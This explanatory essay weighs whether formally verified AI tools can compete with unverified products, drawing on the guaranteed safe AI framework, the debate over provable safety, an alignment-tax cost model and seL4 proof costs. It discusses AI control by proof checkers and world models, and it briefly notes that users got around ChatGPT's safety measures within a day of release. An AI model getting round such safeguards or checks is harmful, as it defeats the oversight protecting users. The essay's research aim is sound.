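# Can formally verified AI tools compete with unverified AI products?

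## What verified AI tools are and what they compete with

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a machine can check, that a computer system meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who argue in *Provably safe systems* for controlling AI by mathematical proof, date the field to the 1980s. They write that by 2000 engineers routinely ran automated provers on chip designs and critical software.

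A verified AI tool does a limited job and comes with a proof covering some stated part of its behaviour. An unverified AI product has no such proof, and its maker sells it on test results, reputation or a good demonstration. Proofs have long required time and scarce expertise, and they have sometimes made tools slower or less accurate. A company that verifies its tool may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, even when both sell a tool for the same narrow job.

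### A proof about the largest number in a list

A function that returns the largest number in a list is small enough to show all the parts of a proof. The Debian Linux distribution includes one as a teaching example, *maximum.dfy*, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the code and the conditions it must meet, side by side, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.

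Call the list $v_0, \dots, v_{n-1}$ and the result $m$. The specification, the precise statement of what the function must do, has three conditions:

- the list is not empty ($n \ge 1$);
- $m$ is one of the numbers in the list;
- $v_i \le m$ for every $i$.

The code takes the first number as its provisional answer and goes through the list, replacing that answer with any larger number it finds. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass: after $k$ numbers, $m$ is in the list and $v_i \le m$ for all $i < k$. At the start, $k = 0$ and $m = v_0$, which exists because the list is not empty. On each pass, either the next number is no larger than $m$, or $m$ takes its value and the earlier numbers are still no larger than $m$. The loop stops at $k = n$, when the invariant implies that no number in the list exceeds $m$. The argument works for any length and any numbers,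 so it covers all non-empty lists, while a million tests would cover at most a million of them.

A proof guarantees only what is in the specification. University of Utah lecture code has a similar function for finding the largest number in a list, but its specification omits the condition that the result must come from the list. The lecture code is correct, but a program that added up the absolute values of all the numbers would also pass, and for the list 3, 8, 5 it would return 16 instead of 8. The Debian file includes the missing condition and a short extra proof that any two results meeting the full specification are equal, because each is in the list and so neither can exceed the other. The introductory guide to Dafny makes the same point with an absolute value function. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a function that always returns 0 meets it.

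Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, while checking a finished proof is quick. Their example is Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics and whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python. Because a wrong proof fails the check, the author can be an AI that nobody trusts. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

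A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted. For the function above, this includes Dafny and the two programs underneath it, Boogie and Z3, which together are far larger than 300 lines. It also includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of these can make the function return a wrong number even though the proof is valid.

### Three kinds of verified AI tool

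In the most familiar kind of verified AI tool, an AI model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a given specification. Researchers call this vericoding. The customer then runs an ordinary program with no neural network in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating old C code into Rust, where the specification is that the two programs behave alike and that the new one is free of listed classes of security hole. The algorithm may also come from a neural network. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, a network had learned to add numbers, an automated method extracted Python code from it, and Dafny then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

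When a neural network has a proven property, the network stays in the product and the proof is about its behavior. For example, a proof might show that a controller's steering command stays within fixed limits for every sensor reading in a stated range. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a large literature of algorithms for such proofs, some of them limited to particular classes of network. Size is one obstacle. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Another obstacle is that the property of interest may have no formal definition. Nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stating safety for the whole vehicle instead, where a rule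 about collisions is possible.

The remaining kind is an unverified AI whose outputs must pass a proof check before anyone acts on them. The AI can be as large and opaque as its maker likes. Dalrymple and colleagues call their general version of this "guaranteed safe AI", a family of designs that also takes in systems verified before deployment, and they build it from three components:

- a world model, a mathematical description of what the AI's outputs would do to its surroundings;
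- a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which has to establish that the output, or the AI as a whole, meets the specification according to the world model.

The list function needed no world model because its answer can be checked from the input and output alone. Checking for harm does require one, because harm depends on what happens afterwards. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens DNA sequences before a machine synthesises them. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, its specification sets a maximum acceptable risk of harmful use, and the verifier must show that a given sequence does not exceed that maximum.

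Verification can give guarantees of different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated attack tools at levels 4 and 5. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof is the special case in which that limit is zero, relative to the world model. How reliable the guarantee is in practice depends on how accurate that model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proven safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower limit is about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and about 90% if it is one in ten thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose approving a system for a limited period at a time and monitoring it for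 signs that the world model has gone wrong.

Unlike ordinary products, a tool that checks proofs must also handle requests for which no proof arrives. It must refuse the request, pass it to a person or fall back on something simpler, though a self-driving car cannot just refuse. A tool's coverage is the share of requests it answers with a proof.

All three kinds suit narrow jobs, mainly because narrow jobs are easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that people can often say what safety means for a single task. To specify a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they would need a definition of harm, though people disagree about borderline cases, and a very detailed model of what happens when someone follows the advice.

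### The rivals and the costs

A verified AI tool's closest rival is an unverified tool that does the same job, such as a C-to-Rust translator with a good record on test programs but no proof of correctness. Customers compare the two on price, speed and features, and treat the proof as one more feature. Testing does provide some evidence of reliability. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided that road conditions stay the same. Tests are a poor guide when people are deliberately looking for failures the tests missed. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

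The other rival is a general model that can translate code as well as do many other tasks. The buyer may already be paying for the general model. If so, using it to translate code costs very little more, and the buyer needs a reason to purchase the verified tool separately.

A verified tool takes more time and expertise to build than either of its rivals. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the verified operating-system kernel seL4 as the product of "gargantuan effort", and a competitor that skips the proof can go on sale in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees demand highly specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software. The Dafny guide gives some idea why. When the verifier rejects a program, either the code doesn't match the specification or the verifier failed to find the proof, and it can be hard to tell which. Somebody also has to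 come up with the loop invariants. In 2025 and 2026 AI models took over much of this work and made it far cheaper, but the sources quoted here on the expense of proofs were written before most of that change.

The last cost is performance: a maker may have to use a smaller network, drop features that nobody can specify, or turn requests away.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a high "safety tax" tempts developers to skip safety measures. They expect the tax to fall with use, because a good specification and a working proof method can serve many AI systems, each at a much lower additional cost, whereas thorough testing must be repeated for each new system. They claim that guaranteed safe AI could plausibly remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. This was a forecast in 2024, and the paper gives no example of a product that had achieved it.

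### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want much more than verified tools. In their plan, powerful hardware would run only software proven to comply with safety rules, drones would not fly without a proof of safety, and AI systems for biochemical design would produce only outputs that are provably safe for humans. The rules would also require hardware providers to enforce them, rather than leaving compliance to the market.

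In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) thinks engineers should start out sceptical of formal proofs about the physical world, because he knows of none for any engineered system. A proof that a drone cannot crash, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox, would have had enormous financial and practical value long before anyone worried about advanced AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he argues, several examples would easily come to mind.

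The closest example Dickson finds is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover short circuits, defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, and such tools do not address the other 80%. He also points out that a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the proof on offer applies to the system that is answering.

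Omohundro granted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects both the need and the technology to change quickly, because attackers armed with AI will find flaws that human attackers miss, and AI systems are getting much better at mathematics. He also argues that software companies made little use of formal methods because testing was good enough where nobody was attacking, and they could repair errors after release. Chip makers, for whom late repairs are expensive, adopted formal methods more widely. If he is right, most software lacks proofs at least as much because of weak demand as because of technical difficulty. His explanation fits software better than the drones and DNA machines Dickson was asking about.

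Some of the disagreement is about what the proposals claim. Dickson takes proving a DNA synthesiser safe to mean predicting what any sequence would do inside a human body, and he notes that the state of the art in 2022 was a simulation of one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a simpler machine, one that provably refuses any sequence not on an approved list. Their 2023 text does refer to designs "provably safe for humans", which gives Dickson's stronger reading some support. The simpler machine is a narrow verified tool of the kind described above.

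Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's suggestion that guaranteed safe AI depends on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is enough for a proof, if the bound is correct. Ammann points to existing or near-term uses in passenger aircraft and railways, but concedes that systems with formally verified properties take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than the ones she hopes to reach.

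The two camps mostly agree about ordinary software. Dickson wants engineers to keep developing code verification, which he thinks will matter as AI comes to run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality, but he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified tools. He doubts that such tools could replace general AI. He calls that idea uncompetitive because he does not expect explicit software to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks it is unstable, because a user can repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and feed the answer to a robot.

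Tegmark and Omohundro had argued the opposite about performance. They held that neural networks are better at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it just as efficiently, so a verified replacement should perform as well. Their evidence in 2023 was thin, mostly that older methods beat networks at some basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation. Omohundro later proposed a less demanding approach in his reply to Hatfield-Dodds. He said nobody has to give up machine learning if a powerful AI accepts formally stated problems and returns each solution with a proof that a simple checker can test.

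## When a buyer would pay for proof: the economic theory

A buyer may prefer the unverified tool even if Tegmark and Omohundro are right that verified code can run as well as the network it replaces, because somebody has to pay for the proof and much of the benefit may go to people other than the buyer. Economists have studied most of the quantities involved, usually in markets unrelated to mathematical proof.

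### The break-even condition

Take a buyer choosing between two tools that do the same narrow job, one verified and one unverified. Over one year, the verified tool is the better purchase when

$$b \cdot s \cdot \Delta p \cdot L \;>\; \frac{F}{n} + g + d$$

The left side is the loss the buyer expects the proof to prevent. $\Delta p$ is the fall in the chance of a serious failure during the year, and $L$ is the total loss from such a failure to everyone it hurts. The buyer bears only a share $s$ of that loss. The buyer's confidence in the certificate, $b$, is the probability the buyer assigns to the proof being genuine and covering the failures that matter. If either condition fails, the verified tool is no safer than its rival.

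The right side is what the buyer gives up. $F$ is the extra fixed cost of specifying the tool, proving it correct and keeping the proof up to date, and $n$ is the number of customers who share that cost. The performance penalty, $g$, is the yearly value of the speed, accuracy or features the buyer loses. The cost of delay, $d$, is what the buyer loses because the verified tool comes out later.

Invented figures show how the terms interact. Suppose the proof costs an extra \$2 million and the tool has 1,000 customers, so each must pay \$2,000 more to cover it. The proof lowers the yearly chance of failure by 1 percentage point, and a failure costs \$500,000, so the proof prevents \$5,000 of expected loss per customer. The buyer bears 30% of that loss, or \$1,500, and has only 50% confidence in the certificate, so the proof is worth \$750 to them. That is less than the extra \$2,000, so the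 buyer chooses the unverified tool, even if the verified one is just as fast and goes on sale the same day.

| Case (invented figures) | Benefit to the buyer | Fixed cost per customer | Room left for $g + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | \$750 | \$2,000 | none (short by \$1,250) |
| $F$ falls twentyfold, to \$100,000 | \$750 | \$100 | \$650 |
| $F$ back at \$2 million, $s = 1$ | \$2,500 | \$2,000 | \$500 |
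| Starting case, but $b = 1$ | \$1,500 | \$2,000 | none (short by \$500) |
| Starting case, but $n = 10{,}000$ | \$750 | \$200 | \$550 |

In the starting case, the buyer turns down a proof that would prevent \$5,000 of loss for \$2,000 if the certificate is sound. But \$3,500 of that saving goes to other people, and the buyer's doubts halve the value it places on the remaining \$1,500.

The condition is a simplification that assumes the seller recovers all of $F$ within the year and the buyer cares only about average losses. A buyer whom a single failure would bankrupt should pay more than the amount on the left side. If the same proof stayed valid for five years without maintenance, its cost would be \$400 per customer per year, and the verified tool would beat the unverified one by \$350 in the starting case.

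### The alignment tax and the fixed cost

AI safety researchers call costs like those on the right side an "alignment tax". Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the term in his 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. Wiktionary's entry for the term lists the talk as the earliest recorded use and notes that he credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want, compared with an unaligned one. The "safety tax" that Dalrymple and colleagues worry about is the same idea. Verification is a narrower goal than alignment, but its costs work the same way.

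AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes between competing on cost, performance and date, which correspond to $F/n$, $g$ and $d$. Most competition involves all three to some degree. A hospital that replaces equipment every ten years can wait for a proof more easily than a start-up racing to release an app.

LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes a "Max Tax" case in which aligning a system destroys all of its performance, leaving only a choice between an unaligned system and none. The same happens with verification when nobody can write a specification for the job. In that case $g$ is the entire value of the tool, and cheaper proofs don't help.

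Christiano distinguished between getting people to pay the tax and reducing it. AI that writes proofs reduces it, mainly through $F$ and partly through $d$. A rule that makes buyers bear more of the loss doesn't change the tax but makes them more willing to pay it.

Because $F$ is a fixed cost, the number of customers matters as much as the cost itself. With the starting figures, the tool needs about 2,700 customers to break even, ignoring any performance penalty or delay. With a million customers, the proof costs each of them \$2. If the tool is built for a single customer, that customer has to pay the full \$2 million, so at the same confidence and share of the loss, a failure would have to cost more than \$1.3 billion to justify the proof. Even a buyer who fully trusted the certificate and bore the whole loss would need \$200 million at stake.

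This favours proofs of components that many products reuse, such as an encryption library or a compiler, over proofs of complete applications. But one specification has to suit all the users. If adapting the specification and proof cost another \$1,000 for each customer, the starting case would lose money with any number of customers, because the benefit to each is only \$750. AI-written proofs therefore help small markets most, and they help more if AI can also do the work specific to each customer.

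### Why the first product on sale has an advantage

Computer security is the closest precedent for a market in which buyers must decide whether to pay for safer software. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. He was disputing the common view that technical measures, including formal proofs of cryptographic protocols, would solve the problem. He later noted in *Security Economics*, a history of the subject, that people often date the field to that paper.

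Anderson named three features of information technology markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy may cost millions, while later copies cost almost nothing. And customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to switch. Together these features tend to produce dominant firms, so entering the market early is extremely valuable. Critics blamed the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" on a moral failing at Microsoft, but Anderson thought it was perfectly rational in such markets.

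Most of this enters the break-even condition through $d$. At first $d$ is only what the buyer loses by waiting. Once the buyer has installed the unverified rival, it also includes the cost of switching. Suppose the proof has become twenty times cheaper and the buyer has \$650 to spare, but retraining staff on the verified tool would cost \$1,000. The buyer stays with the unverified tool for that year, although they would have chosen the verified one if both had gone on sale together. Network economics offers a way to value this advantage, since a vendor's customer base should be worth the total cost to those customers of moving to a competitor.

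Security can also make a product less appealing to the people who build on it. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications bypassed them or ran with administrator privileges. Anderson argued that this was because mandatory security would have made application developers' work harder, and a platform needs developers even more than it needs users. Here the performance penalty falls first on developers, so the platform's owner has good reason to avoid it.

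Anderson's argument is strongest for platforms such as operating systems. A tool that translates C into Rust takes in ordinary C and produces ordinary Rust, so customers can easily switch translators, and the tool gains little from having many other users. For narrow tools with standard inputs and outputs, being late to market should therefore be less of a disadvantage than his examples suggest. The delay also shrinks if AI can write in days a proof that once took years.

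### Whether the buyer believes the certificate

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what happens when buyers cannot see quality. Its main example is the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The quality $x$ of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $1.5x$, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows $x$. At a price $p$, only owners who value their cars at $p$ or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then $p/2$, which is worth $0.75p$ to a buyer. This is less than the price at any $p$, so nobody buys. If both sides could see the quality, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car.

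The maker of a verified tool is in the same position as the owner of a good car. If buyers can't tell a serious proof from an empty claim, they will pay only what the average product labeled "verified" is worth. Suppose buyers bear the whole loss but $F$ is still \$2 million. Even with no performance penalty or delay, they will pay for the proof only if they are more than 40% confident that it is serious. If careless sellers push confidence below that, serious sellers stop paying for proofs, and the average gets worse again. Cheaper proofs can sell to much more suspicious buyers. When $F$ is \$100,000 and the buyer bears 30% of the loss, confidence of about 7% is enough.

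Test scores don't solve the problem. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) simulates a market for AI systems in which some of the bad systems score as high on accuracy as the good ones. Buyers see an accuracy label and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In an invented example, if half the systems are bad and half of those score as high as the good ones, a high score raises the chance that a system is good from one half to two thirds, but a third of the buyers who rely on the score still get a bad one.

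Akerlof's car owners learn how good their cars are after driving them for a while. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, and protection against rare failures is close to that. Suppose an unverified tool has a 1% chance of failing each year and a verified one never fails. The unverified tool still has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from experience about which tool is safer, and a tool can earn a good reputation through luck.

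A proof ought to help here, because a buyer can run the proof checker without trusting the seller, but some evidence from markets for credence goods suggests caution. In these markets an expert, such as a mechanic, both decides what the customer needs and sells it. "Verifiability" means that the customer can check which treatment the expert provided, but not whether it was the right one. In theory this is enough for honest trade, since experts can set prices that leave them no reason to prefer the wrong treatment. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty (2025)* notes that experiments have often failed to confirm this. In its own simulations, where language models played both customers and experts, no customer approached an expert under verifiability. Most experts set prices that gave them a reason to choose the cheap treatment every time, but customers stayed away even from an expert whose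 prices gave no such reason.

Language models playing a market game are weak evidence about companies buying software, but the game resembles the sale of a verified tool in one respect. A customer can check that the code meets the specification but may not be able to tell whether it is the right specification, and a seller can save money by proving the code against an easy one, such as the incomplete specification in the Utah lecture code. Doubts about the trusted base also lower $b$.

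Outside evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson thought it worked badly. Under the Orange Book, an older American security standard, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. The European scheme that followed made vendors pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Vendors could then look for the most lenient laboratory. None of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on ended satisfactorily, though this is one expert's experience, not a survey. A machine-checked proof leaves the laboratory much less discretion, but a vendor can still look for a specification that is easy to meet.

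He also pointed out that a certificate can harm the person it is meant to protect. If someone uses a forged digital signature against you, you would want a court to order the release of the system's documentation, but the court may be less willing to do so if the system has an official certificate.

Akerlof described several institutions that deal with hidden quality, including brand names, licences and guarantees. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, who knows how good the proof is. The buyer's confidence in the certificate then hardly matters, provided the seller can pay. But the seller can also offer a guarantee without a proof. In the starting case, covering the buyer's share of the extra failures costs the seller an average of \$1,500 per customer, while the proof costs \$2,000, so the unverified tool with a guarantee is the cheaper product. Once the proof costs \$100 per customer,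 proving the tool is the cheaper way to provide the same guarantee.

Software guarantees are also hard to back because one flaw can hit every customer at once. The seller would then owe the buyers' 30% share to all thousand customers, a total of \$150 million. A small company may be unable to make that promise credibly, which gives it more reason to offer a proof.

### How large the loss is, and who bears it

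Anderson's best evidence about who bears the loss comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security, but spent more effectively, and had much less fraud. So a larger $s$ may change what buyers spend on as well as how much they are willing to spend. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways.

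Many losses from insecure software fall on strangers. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might pay \$100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves, but would hardly pay \$1 to stop criminals using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a related argument from 2000, when Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable vulnerability credits, like carbon credits. When losses fall on strangers, $s$ is close to zero, and the buyer has almost no reason to pay for a proof, however cheap it becomes. If $s$ were 1% in the worked example, the benefit would be \$25, less than the \$100 cost of the cheaper proof.

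Demand for proof also depends on how much of a loss falls on the person choosing the tool. A manager may bear very little of it even when the company bears it all. Anderson noted that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because this lowers their chance of being fired when things go wrong. A verified tool from an unknown maker is therefore risky for the manager, even if it is safer for the company.

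The size of $\Delta p$ depends on whether anyone is attacking. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 10%, but his inputs imply 1%.) Because the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender has to find nearly all of them. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, so $\Delta p$ should be larger for software under attack than for software that only has to cope with accidents.

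Anderson thought one way out was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for people to find all its bugs. He doubted this would happen soon, because such a design would make applications harder to write, which would deter developers. Putting a small verified component inside a larger product is a similar idea, and the same objection applies if the component restricts what the rest of the product can do.

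### Cheap output and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply several of these ideas to AI in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper about the approach of artificial general intelligence. They argue that AI is making output cheap while the ability to check it stays scarce. They use "verification" to mean people checking that work is right, to whatever standard, so "checking" is the clearer word here.

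Their model ranks tasks $i$ from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and gives each task two costs:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \, t(i)}{S}$$

The cost of automating a task, $c_A$, falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge, combined as $K$, grow. The cost of checking the result, $c_H$, depends on an expert's wage $w$, the time $t(i)$ until a mistake would show, and the expert's experience $S$. That time can range from milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler to years for a bad venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford to check the result when $c_H$ is below a budget $B$.

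As computing power grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%. Checking doesn't get cheaper, and may get more expensive, because AI takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience. This leaves a growing set of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone". They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, since a firm that bears little of the damage has little reason to pay for checking. In their account, a firm's checking budget falls towards its minimum as its liability approaches zero, just as the left side of the break-even condition shrinks when $s$ falls. They predict a lemons market for AI agents, in which cheap unaudited work crowds out careful work.

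The conclusion assumes that human time and experience limit how much checking anyone can do, and that an AI checking another AI shares its blind spots and so misses the same errors. The core model also takes wages and checking budgets as given, although a shortage of checkers would presumably change both. Much of the discussion of market failure is a sketch, with the full treatment left for a later version.

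Formal proof fits the first two assumptions poorly. A proof checker is a program, so its capacity grows with computing power instead of with the number of experts. It also applies fixed rules, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof. The paper lists mathematical proofs among its cases of easy checking, where confirming an answer is far easier than understanding how the AI found it. It also reclassifies any check that becomes measurable, such as passing a unit test, as ordinary execution, which AI makes cheap. On these definitions, a job with a good formal specification is no longer in the scarce category. The jobs that remain there are scarce partly by definition, because they are the ones nobody has yet found a cheap way to check.

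The argument still applies to the specification. When people wrote the proofs, both the specification and the proof required scarce experts. AI takes over much of the proving, so the specification becomes the main demand on experts' time. Someone with judgment and knowledge of the job has to decide whether it describes what the customer wants. If the same AI writes both the specification and the program, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. Most of the long-term work that worries Catalini and colleagues, such as corporate strategy, has no formal specification. Their model therefore supports verified tools for narrow jobs more than it supports the idea that proofs could make AI agents trustworthy in general.

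In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini told Murray that the profits will go to companies that understand the risks of AI and can underwrite them, a business he calls "liability as a service". Such a company would be a natural customer for proofs, because it bears the loss itself and can employ people who know how to read a specification. But it could also decide that testing and a large capital reserve are cheaper.

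### What the theory leaves open

These theories give the direction of each term's effect but not its size. $F$ and $g$ are the easiest to measure, from project accounts and speed tests. The share $s$ depends on contracts and liability law, and $b$ depends on what buyers believe. $\Delta p$ may be the hardest to measure, because it compares two rates of rare failure and one of the tools may have had little use. It can also determine which tool wins. If the proof lowers the yearly chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the benefit in the worked example is \$75, and the verified tool loses even after its proof becomes twenty times cheaper. If the reduction is 5 points, the benefit is \$3,750 and the verified tool can win at the original cost.

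AI lowers $F$ by writing proofs. It may raise $\Delta p$ by helping attackers find flaws in unverified software, as Omohundro expects, or lower it by helping the software's developers find them first. The theory does not determine which of these two effects on $\Delta p$ is larger.

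## What proofs written by people have cost

The fullest record of what a proof costs comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs). People wrote the proofs for seL4 and other systems of its generation before AI could help, so their costs are a historical baseline, not current ones.

### The seL4 kernel

Most accounts of seL4 cite 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The team started the design in 2005 and finished the main proof in July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks down the effort.

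The team wrote an abstract specification, which states what each kernel operation must do, and a prototype in the programming language Haskell. A translator turned the prototype into an executable specification, which describes how the kernel carries out those operations. The engineers then wrote the C code to match the prototype. The proof has two steps. The design proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows, and the code proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows.

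| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including the prototype | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| Code proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

These are all rough estimates, because the team counted its effort week by week only for some later proofs. The nine person-years spent on tools went into research that another project could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a team applying the same methods to a new kernel to need about 6 person-years for the proof and 8 in all. They estimated the cost at \$362 per line of C for the whole project and \$127 per line for a repeat.

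Work on invariants took 80% of the effort on the design proof, or 6.4 person-years. The function that finds the largest number in a list needed only one invariant, about one loop. A kernel has many, and every operation must preserve all of them. One of seL4's invariants is that every thread in the ready queue (the list of tasks waiting for the processor) can run. Any operation that suspends, wakes or deletes a thread could break this, so the proof has to cover each of those operations.

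The specifications took only half a person-year, about 5% of the verification work specific to seL4. That figure leaves out much of the thinking behind them, which was done during the two person-years spent on the prototype. Even so, an AI able to write the proofs would have saved most of the effort.

Further proofs about the same kernel took much less work. Proving that programs cannot change memory they have no right to change took the team 7.4 person-months. Proving that programs cannot read each other's secrets took another 40.7, nearly half of it spent reworking the specification and repairing the earlier proofs. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving secrecy directly for the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years. They could avoid that because they had already proved that the code matched a much simpler description.

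The proof work also uncovered many bugs. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before the code proof began in earnest, and the verifiers found another 144. Many were simple typos or misreadings of the specification, but these were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### Lines of proof per line of code

The usual figures for seL4 give 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann uses them in a blog post, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), to calculate that each line of C took half a person-day to prove.

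Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, disputes this summary in a post on his blog, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025). He says that the 200,000 lines include proofs that a program generated, and that people wrote only 165,000. He also leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools, which gives 11 person-years of effort. He counts 8,500 lines of code, so his ratio of proof to code is 19. But Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proof covered only 7,500 lines of the C because it left out the code that starts the machine, which would make the ratio 22. The group's website also describes all 200,000 lines as handwritten, which contradicts Heiser's account.

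Heiser compares seL4 with several other verified systems. CertiKOS is another kernel, and SeKVM is a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Their developers, like seL4's, guided the proofs step by step. Ironclad's developers used Dafny, which finds many of the steps automatically.

| System | Code (thousands of lines) | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
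|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 5 |

CompCert, a verified C compiler, is harder to place in the table because its published totals combine the compiler and its proof. Its developers wrote both in Coq, a proof assistant. The proof shows that the processor instructions CompCert produces behave as the original C program does. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reported 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. By 2018, the total was about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

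*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) divides CompCert's text into 44% proofs, 21% statements to prove and supporting definitions, and 24% compiler code and definitions of the programming languages. That is 1.8 lines of proof for each line in the last group, or 2.7 if the statements and supporting definitions count as proof. The proof is about five or six times as long as the compiler code alone.

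Experts worked at a similar pace in both projects. Leroy's figures come to 12,500 lines per person-year, counting the program as well as the proof, and Heiser's come to 15,000 for seL4. The two systems differed more in how much proof they needed than in how fast experts could write it.

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless because it doesn't reflect what the proof establishes. For a function that sorts a list, proving only that the output is in order takes much less work than also proving that it contains each number as many times as the input does. The code is the same either way, so the weaker proof has a lower ratio. A low ratio can therefore result from better tools or an easier specification, and a buyer comparing two verified products can't tell which from the ratio alone.

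### How proof effort grows

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a better way to predict cost and found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains the method. The size of a statement is the number of distinct named concepts needed to write it, including all the concepts in their definitions. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the result, including every supporting result from the same project. The data came from 15,018 results in six projects, four of them parts of seL4. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the best-fitting curve was

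$$\text{lines of proof} \approx 0.04325\,x^2 - 4.399\,x + 100.4$$

where $x$ is the size of the statement. The main theorem has $x = 949$, for which the formula gives about 34,900 lines. The real proof has 32,214. A statement half that size would need about 7,800 lines, so doubling the statement makes the proof about 4.5 times as long.

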